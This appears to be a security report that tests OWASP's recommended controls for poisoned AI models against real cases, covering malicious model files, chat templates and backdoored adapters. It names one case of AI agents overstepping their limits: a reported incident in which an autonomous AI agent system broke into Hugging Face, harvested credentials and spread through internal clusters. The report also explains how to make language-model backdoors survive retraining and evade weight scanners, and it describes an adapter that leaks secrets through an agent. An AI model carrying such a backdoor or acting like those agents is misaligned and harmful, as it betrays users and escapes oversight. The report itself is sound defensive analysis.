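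The attack works only if the receiver has set up the agent so that it runs the model's commands without asking for approval, can reach a secret, and has some route to the outside network. The researchers' environment blocked most network traffic, but the data got out through a basic service that such environments usually need. They ran the attack in a laboratory with test secrets, so the result shows that it is feasible but not that anyone has used it.

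### Survival through the receiver's own training

The Exchange warns that unwanted behaviour can survive when a receiver trains a supplied model further. An early and much-cited example is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), in which models learned to misbehave in response to a cue such as a particular year. Haryati and Zychlinski recount that the behaviour persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. More recent experiments support the Exchange's claim, but their results vary widely.

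*MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested a backdoor that makes a model reveal its system message when the input reaches a certain length. The attack still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. The model sorted articles almost as well as one without a backdoor (91.55% against 91.68%), so its performance would have given the receiver no reason to suspect a backdoor.

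Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, found that ordinary backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of clean fine-tuning. They then designed one to last. The gradient is the direction of change that would increase a model's errors fastest, and training repeatedly nudges the weights the opposite way. If the gradient for the clean task points away from the one for the backdoor, further training erases the backdoor. The attacker therefore searches for a trigger that makes the two directions as similar as possible, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them:

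similarity = (g_b · g_c) / (‖g_b‖ ‖g_c‖)

Here g_b is the backdoor gradient and g_c is the clean-task gradient. In one comparison, on classifying text as positive or negative, an ordinary trigger had a similarity of 0.20, and its success rate fell from 100% to 70% after clean fine-tuning on the same task. The optimised trigger had a similarity of 0.60, and its success rate stayed at 100%. Across the experiments on Qwen and Llama models, the optimised backdoor kept over 99% of its effectiveness. The attacker doesn't need to know what the receiver will train the model on, but the method relies on the model staying good at the task the attacker chose. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes another attempt to strengthen a backdoor in advance, this time in coding agents that later undergo reinforcement learning.

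A backdoor can also enter much earlier, during a model's initial training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the data for this stage. With only one of the two designs for these documents, the backdoor survived clean instruction training, preference training and reinforcement learning in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The other design planted a much weaker backdoor. Before the later training, the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks with the poison and 58.3% without it.

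The clearest case of removal comes from Li and colleagues, who planted a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests after a Shakespearean sentence. They then retrained each model on 50 examples of refusing such requests. The table shows how often the models complied:

| Model | With trigger, before | With trigger, after | Without trigger, before | Without trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
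| Qwen 4B Instruct | 56% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 4B | 64% | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3B Instruct | 82% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3B | 96% | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama 1B | 84% | 86% | 78% | 70% |

Retraining nearly eliminated the backdoor in Qwen 4B Instruct and failed in the other four models. But a hidden backdoor clearly survived in only two of those four. Llama 1B complied with most harmful requests even without the trigger, so the trigger could make little difference. Llama 3B stopped refusing harmful requests altogether after the retraining, which is worse for the receiver but no longer a hidden backdoor.

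The success with Qwen 4B Instruct may also be partly because the backdoor was weak to begin with. In the survey's other experiments, the same attack worked on that model only 4% to about 30% of the time before any treatment. A receiver who retrained on thousands of examples rather than fifty might do better.

The Exchange is therefore right that the behaviour can survive, though ordinary backdoors often weaken. A receiver who doesn't know the trigger can't assume either outcome, because the model performs about as well on the new task with or without the backdoor.

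### Poisoned weights in public circulation

The malicious models on public hubs that JFrog, ReversingLabs, HiddenLayer and Düzgün had reported by the end of November 2026 did harm through code or chat templates. None of the reports described weights that someone had trained or edited to misbehave. PoisonGPT was put on a public hub only as a demonstration, and OWASP lists scenarios involving malicious LoRA adapters without naming an incident. As of early December 2026, these sources therefore contain no confirmed case of an attacker circulating poisoned weights or adapters to harm the people who downloaded them, but they do not cover everything on the hubs.

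Such attacks may be rare because criminals have easier options. Malware that steals passwords can benefit an attacker as soon as somebody runs it, whereas a backdoor in the weights does so only if the receiver uses the model for a suitable task and, in many designs, if the attacker can get the trigger into the model's input. The attacker may not know who has downloaded the model. However, training a backdoored adapter is cheap, and the spread of agents that run commands increases the possible reward.

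The other explanation is that poisoned weights are in circulation and nobody has noticed them. Malware scanners look for code, and Düzgün's scan of the hub did not examine the weights. Lelle's experiments show how a backdoored adapter can pass the standard test for its task. Even PoisonGPT is not an example of successful detection, since Huynh and Hardouin say that Hugging Face disabled the repository because the two of them had publicly admitted that the model was malicious.

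The lack of reports is better evidence that some attacks haven't happened than that others haven't. If a poisoned model made many agents send secrets to the same server, the traffic would leave traces in network logs, and an investigator would probably connect them eventually. But a model that recommended a certain product, or occasionally let a malicious prompt through, would be hard to distinguish from one that makes mistakes.

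## The recommended controls, tested against the cases

OWASP divides the controls for entry 3.1.3 between the supplier and the receiver. The supplier has to secure its development environment, for instance by protecting the database that holds its training data. The receiver has four controls: managing the supply chain, limiting the effect of unwanted behaviour, making the model less sensitive to poison, and adversarial robust distillation, which means training a new model to imitate the supplied one.

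OWASP's list starts with limiting the effect of a poisoned model, which works even if nobody finds the poison. The receiver assumes the model may misbehave and gives it little power to do harm, for example by having a person approve payments or by keeping passwords away from an agent.

OWASP gives more practical advice in the 2025 edition of the Top 10. It tells receivers to vet their suppliers, keep a signed inventory of components, check signatures and file hashes, and red-team a model (attack it on purpose to find its failures) before adopting it. The red teaming should cover the receiver's intended uses, because a supplier can fine-tune a model to do well on published benchmarks.

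### Pinning, hashing and signing

The simplest check on origin is to pin a version. Each version of a Hugging Face repository has its own identifier, and a receiver who specifies one keeps getting that version, whatever the publisher uploads later. Pinning a Mir2k model before 26 November would have kept out the harmful template that came later, but someone who first found the model on 27 November would have pinned the harmful version.

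A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a hash of 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing a single weight in the model produces a completely different hash. The receiver computes the hash of the downloaded file and compares it with the expected value. This check is weak if the expected value comes from the same hub as the file, because an intruder who can replace the file can usually get the hub to display a matching hash.

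In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset that ran code on a machine processing it, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agents then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models were involved, Fortune (2026) reported. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* calls the company's later findings "bounded" because the absence of an unauthorised software package doesn't prove that the intruders had no write access.

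If intruders with such access had replaced a popular model, the hub could have shown a hash that matched the replacement. A receiver who had saved the original hash, or got it from the supplier's own website, would have noticed the change.

A signature ties the hashes to an identity. The publisher's signing program lists every file in the model's folder with its hash, and signs the list with a private key. The receiver's program recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list, and checks the signature with the matching public key. It also has to check that the key belongs to the publisher the receiver expected. If Open-OSS had signed its fake copy of Privacy Filter, the signature would have been valid, but the key would have belonged to Open-OSS, not OpenAI.

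With Sigstore, a signing system that *Sentry* (2025) describes, publishers don't have to keep a key safe for years. They log in through an existing account, and a public log records their identity and signature. An intruder at the hub could still replace the model, but could not sign it as the original publisher without also taking over that publisher's account or key.

The Exchange is out of date in stating that no standard exists for signing all of a model's files together, and that a group at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) is working on a specification. Google (2025) announced the first stable version of the group's signing library in April 2025, with NVIDIA and HiddenLayer as partners. On 25 June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the signature format. One OMS signature can cover weights,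 configuration files, datasets and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads.

Adoption is patchier. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, and HiddenLayer says that Google's model hub, Kaggle, is adopting the format too. NVIDIA, HiddenLayer and Google all helped to write the format. On open hubs, publishers rarely sign a whole release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) explains that if a signature covers only the weights, an attacker can change a template or configuration file without invalidating the signature.

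After these checks, the receiver records the model in an AI bill of materials (AIBOM). OWASP suggests listing the model's origin, version, hashes, training data sources and software dependencies, and who is responsible for it. The record saves time when a warning comes out, though it doesn't stop an attack. For example, a company that has the hash of every model it runs can check for the files that Düzgün reported. But much of the information comes from the supplier, and OWASP concedes that false or incomplete claims about origin make the control less effective.

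### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that a particular publisher released these exact files, but it doesn't rule out poisoning. An attacker can train a backdoored adapter, sign it and publish it. An honest supplier can also unknowingly sign a poisoned model if somebody has tampered with the training data.

People who run compressed models have a further problem. If the developer signed the full-precision weights, that signature does not cover a volunteer's GGUF conversion. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, write the compressed file Q as the result of a transformation T:

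Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

W stands for the full-precision weights, θ for the compression recipe, and C for the calibration data used to identify which weights matter most. M covers the other parts, such as the chat template, and E is the computing environment, including the compiler settings. The volunteer can sign the published file, Q, but Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest volunteer could put an equally valid signature on a backdoored file. A better check is to repeat the conversion and compare the result's hash with the published file's hash.

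Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two had no weight file, and none of the other 198 recorded enough information to repeat the conversion exactly. This result overstates the problem, because GGUF has no field for the environment and every file was bound to fail that part of the test. In a trial on four of the repositories, they supplied two missing details and reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit.

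An exact match shows only that the conversion was honest. If W already contains a backdoor, repeating the conversion reproduces the backdoor too.

### Safe formats, scanners and isolated loading

A receiver who accepted only safetensors files would have been safe from nullifAI, whose commands were in a pickle file. Hugging Face released a tool that converts PyTorch models to safetensors, according to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025), though many older models still exist only as pickle files.

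The format protects only the file in the repository that holds the weights, and privacy-filter did its damage through a separate script. Some legitimate models also need their own Python code. Hugging Face's libraries have a setting, trust_remote_code, that should stop such code from running until the user allows it. In 2026 the security company Zafran found several ways to bypass this check in diffusers, a library with about seven million downloads a month. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) explains how they worked.

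One flaw arose when the user did not ask for custom code. The library turned the empty setting into the word "None" and looked for a file called None.py in the repository. The check did not look for that file, so an attacker only had to upload one. The library also fetched a model in two requests and checked only the configuration file from the first. An attacker who changed the configuration between the requests, which were about 0.3 seconds apart in Zafran's tests, could get code past the check. Pinning a version should prevent this, since both requests would then return the same files. In a third case, loading a model from a local copy skipped the check.

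Hugging Face fixed these flaws in diffusers 0.38.0 on 1 May 2026. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in transformers, Hugging Face's main library for language models, and the company's security team has acknowledged it. A receiver who chose a safetensors model and left trust_remote_code off could still have run an attacker's code.

File scanners can be good at finding such code before anyone loads the model, but they detect only what their makers thought to look for. Picklescan missed nullifAI, and ReversingLabs caught it with a scanner that worked differently. OWASP also recommends listing a model's layers without loading it, to find custom ones that could contain code. None of these methods can find a backdoor in the weights.

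Isolated loading covers some of what scanners miss. The receiver loads the model on a machine with no secrets and no network access, gives it ordinary or random inputs, and watches for suspicious activity. The nullifAI files would have tried to open a connection and failed. Privacy-filter is a harder test, because its malware ran only on Windows and isolated environments often run Linux. On Linux, the receiver might have seen only a failed request to a text-sharing site. Isolation also has to continue after the test, because malware that delays its activity could still run if the receiver moves the model to an ordinary machine.

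### Scanning for backdoors

Microsoft (2026) treats malware in model files as a job for ordinary malware scanning, and has built a separate scanner for backdoors in the weights. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes how this scanner works, which requires the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or of what the backdoor does.

The scanner depends on a model's tendency to memorise the examples that taught it the backdoor. It gives the model only the marker that comes before a user's message and lets it write what follows, 510 times with different settings. A poisoned model often reproduces its poisoned examples, trigger included. The scanner then collects phrases that recur in these outputs and tries each one in front of some ordinary prompts. It gives each candidate x a score:

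L(x) = average over prompts of (γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div)

A real trigger should make all three terms low. L_attn measures how much the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate phrase, and it should be low for a trigger because backdoored models tend to process the trigger almost separately. L_ent is mainly the entropy, or unpredictability, of the output. If four next words are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits, but if one has a 97% chance and the others 1% each, it falls to about 0.24 bits. L_div measures how likely the model's normal answer still is when the candidate is present. The Greek letters set the weight of each term. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

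The scanner detected 36 of 41 models poisoned to repeat a fixed sentence when triggered, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models poisoned to write insecure code when triggered, which is a harder task. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The researchers poisoned some of them with LoRA, so the results have some bearing on adapters.

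Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. Even if the true rate were one in five, the scanner would have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13, and a one-in-five rate would be unworkable for a hub with hundreds of thousands of models. The poisoned models were also convenient test cases, because the triggers were fixed phrases and the researchers had planted nearly all the backdoors themselves. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use a trigger that varies with context, or train the model to ignore phrases that only nearly match the trigger.

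*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) suggests how much a different trigger could matter. Its backdoor responded to messages that showed an obsession with a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt had anything to do with the backdoor. The experiment tested only the scanner's first step, with one sampling setting instead of 510, so the full scanner might do better. But when the trigger is a topic or a tone, no single phrase recurs across the outputs.

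Another approach is to monitor the model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity separated normal behaviour from imminent misbehaviour almost perfectly in test models. The training examples did not need to contain the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that set off the backdoor, which a receiver doesn't have. This is a fair objection to using the classifiers to test a model before adoption, but a weaker one to using them to monitor a deployed model, because the attacker then supplies the trigger.

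### Removing a backdoor

OWASP's "poison robust model" control includes two ways to treat a model after training. Pruning removes neurons that the model doesn't need for its intended task, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. Fine-tuning on clean data overwrites the malicious pattern, and can be combined with pruning.

Selective Amnesia is a more drastic form of fine-tuning. The receiver first trains the model on clean inputs with random labels, to erase both the backdoor and the model's ability to do its proper task. The receiver then restores that ability by training the model on a small set of correctly labelled examples. OWASP says the method can take as little as 0.1% of the original training data, and that on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it ran about 30 times faster than training from scratch.

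These figures are of little use to the receiver of a language model. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so 0.1% is 60 images. For a language model trained on 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), 0.1% would be 10 billion tokens, and the receiver rarely has any of the original data. The first step is also more destructive for a general language model, which would lose much of what made it worth downloading, while a digit classifier that forgets its task only has to relearn ten digits. The method is more plausible for a narrow classifier, such as Lelle's prompt filter, but OWASP gives no figures for language models of any kind.

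More recent work on language models has had mixed results. Experiments by Cui, Li and their colleagues showed that clean fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that adversarial training even made the backdoors in the Sleeper Agents experiments harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a more promising specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, which trains the model to behave well while its internal activity is disturbed. In the models tested, this improved backdoor removal without requiring knowledge of the trigger.

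*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) combines pruning with a search for the trigger, defined as the prompt prefix that makes the model's output most malicious. The search requires scoring malice, which is feasible when a backdoor produces abuse or dangerous instructions. But in Lelle's filter, the harmful output is the word "benign", which is also usually the right answer to a harmless prompt.

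Adversarial robust distillation replaces the model instead of repairing it. The receiver trains a new model to copy the old one's answers, including its answers to deliberately difficult inputs. If the trigger never appears among those inputs, the new model has less opportunity to learn the backdoor. The receiver has to do another round of training, which they may have downloaded a model to avoid.

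### Ensembles without the training set

The Exchange is inconsistent about model ensembles. The text of entry 3.1.3 includes them among the controls that remain for the receiver, but the list below it leaves the controls for broad model poisoning, including ensembles, to the supplier. The list is right, given OWASP's own definition of an ensemble. Under that definition, the developer randomly splits the training set and trains a model on each part, and the system ignores an answer that deviates from those of the other models. A receiver who has only the finished weights can't do this because they don't have the training set.

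The receiver can run models from different suppliers and compare their answers. This is easy and sensible for a prompt filter, since a second filter would probably flag many of the attacks that a backdoored one let through. It is harder for open-ended text, because two clean models will word an answer differently. The models may also share a base model or a poisoned dataset, in which case their agreement is little evidence that the output is safe. The comparison also has to happen before anything acts on the output. The adapter that Haryati and Zychlinski trained sent its secret at the start of the conversation, so a later comparison would not have prevented the leak.

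### The controls against four cases

The table assumes a receiver who finds each model on a hub and would otherwise use it as its page suggests. The adapter is a prompt filter like Lelle's. The attacker trained it and published it as a safetensors file.

| Control | nullifAI | privacy-filter | Mir2k | Backdoored adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting the supplier | May detect | May detect | May detect | May detect |
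| Pinning a version | Does not help | Does not help | Limits damage | Does not help |
| Hash from the hub | Does not help | Does not help | Does not help | Does not help |
| Signature from the expected publisher | Does not help | Prevents | Does not help | Does not help |
| AIBOM | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage |
| Accepting only safetensors | Prevents | Does not help | Does not help | Does not help |
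| Scanning files for malware | May detect | May detect | May detect | Does not help |
| Isolated loading | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage | Does not help |
| Red teaming | Does not help | Does not help | May detect | May detect |
| Scanning weights for backdoors | Does not help | Does not help | Does not help | May detect |
| Pruning or clean fine-tuning | Does not help | Does not help | Does not help | Limits damage |
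| Comparing with another supplier's model | Does not help | Does not help | May detect | May detect |
| Limiting the model's power | Does not help | Does not help | Does not help | Limits damage |

Vetting gets the same rating in all four cases because each publisher could have looked suspicious, but a patient attacker can build a respectable account first. A company that accepts models only from a short list of known suppliers would have avoided all four publishers, but it would also have given up most of what a hub offers.

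A signature would have prevented the privacy-filter attack only if OpenAI signed its releases and the receiver required OpenAI's signature. Mir2k's "uncensored" models had no equivalent signature to check, because the person who modified a model is its publisher.

A strict safetensors rule would also have kept out Mir2k's GGUF files. That doesn't count in the rule's favor, because many programs for local models need GGUF and a safetensors model can come with a malicious chat template in a separate file.

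Isolation helps against Mir2k if the model file exists only inside the isolated environment. The command in the model's answers extracted the malware from that file, so the command would have failed on the user's ordinary machine. If the user had run it inside the isolated environment, the malware would have been confined there. Limiting what the model itself could do would have made no difference, because the attack relied on a person to run the command.

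Red teaming would have exposed Mir2k's templates immediately, but only if done after 26 November. In the nullifAI case, red teaming could have done harm, because loading the file to test the model starts the attack.

The marks for the adapter are the least certain. Lelle caught most or all of the poisoned adapters by probing, depending on the phrases tried, but did not test whether fine-tuning removed the backdoor. Backdoors are harder for Microsoft's scanner to detect in a filter than in a chatbot, because a filter that can answer only "injection" or "benign" is predictable even without a trigger. An AIBOM limits the damage only after somebody has discovered the backdoor. Limiting the filter's power means having other defences behind it that could stop an attack it lets through.
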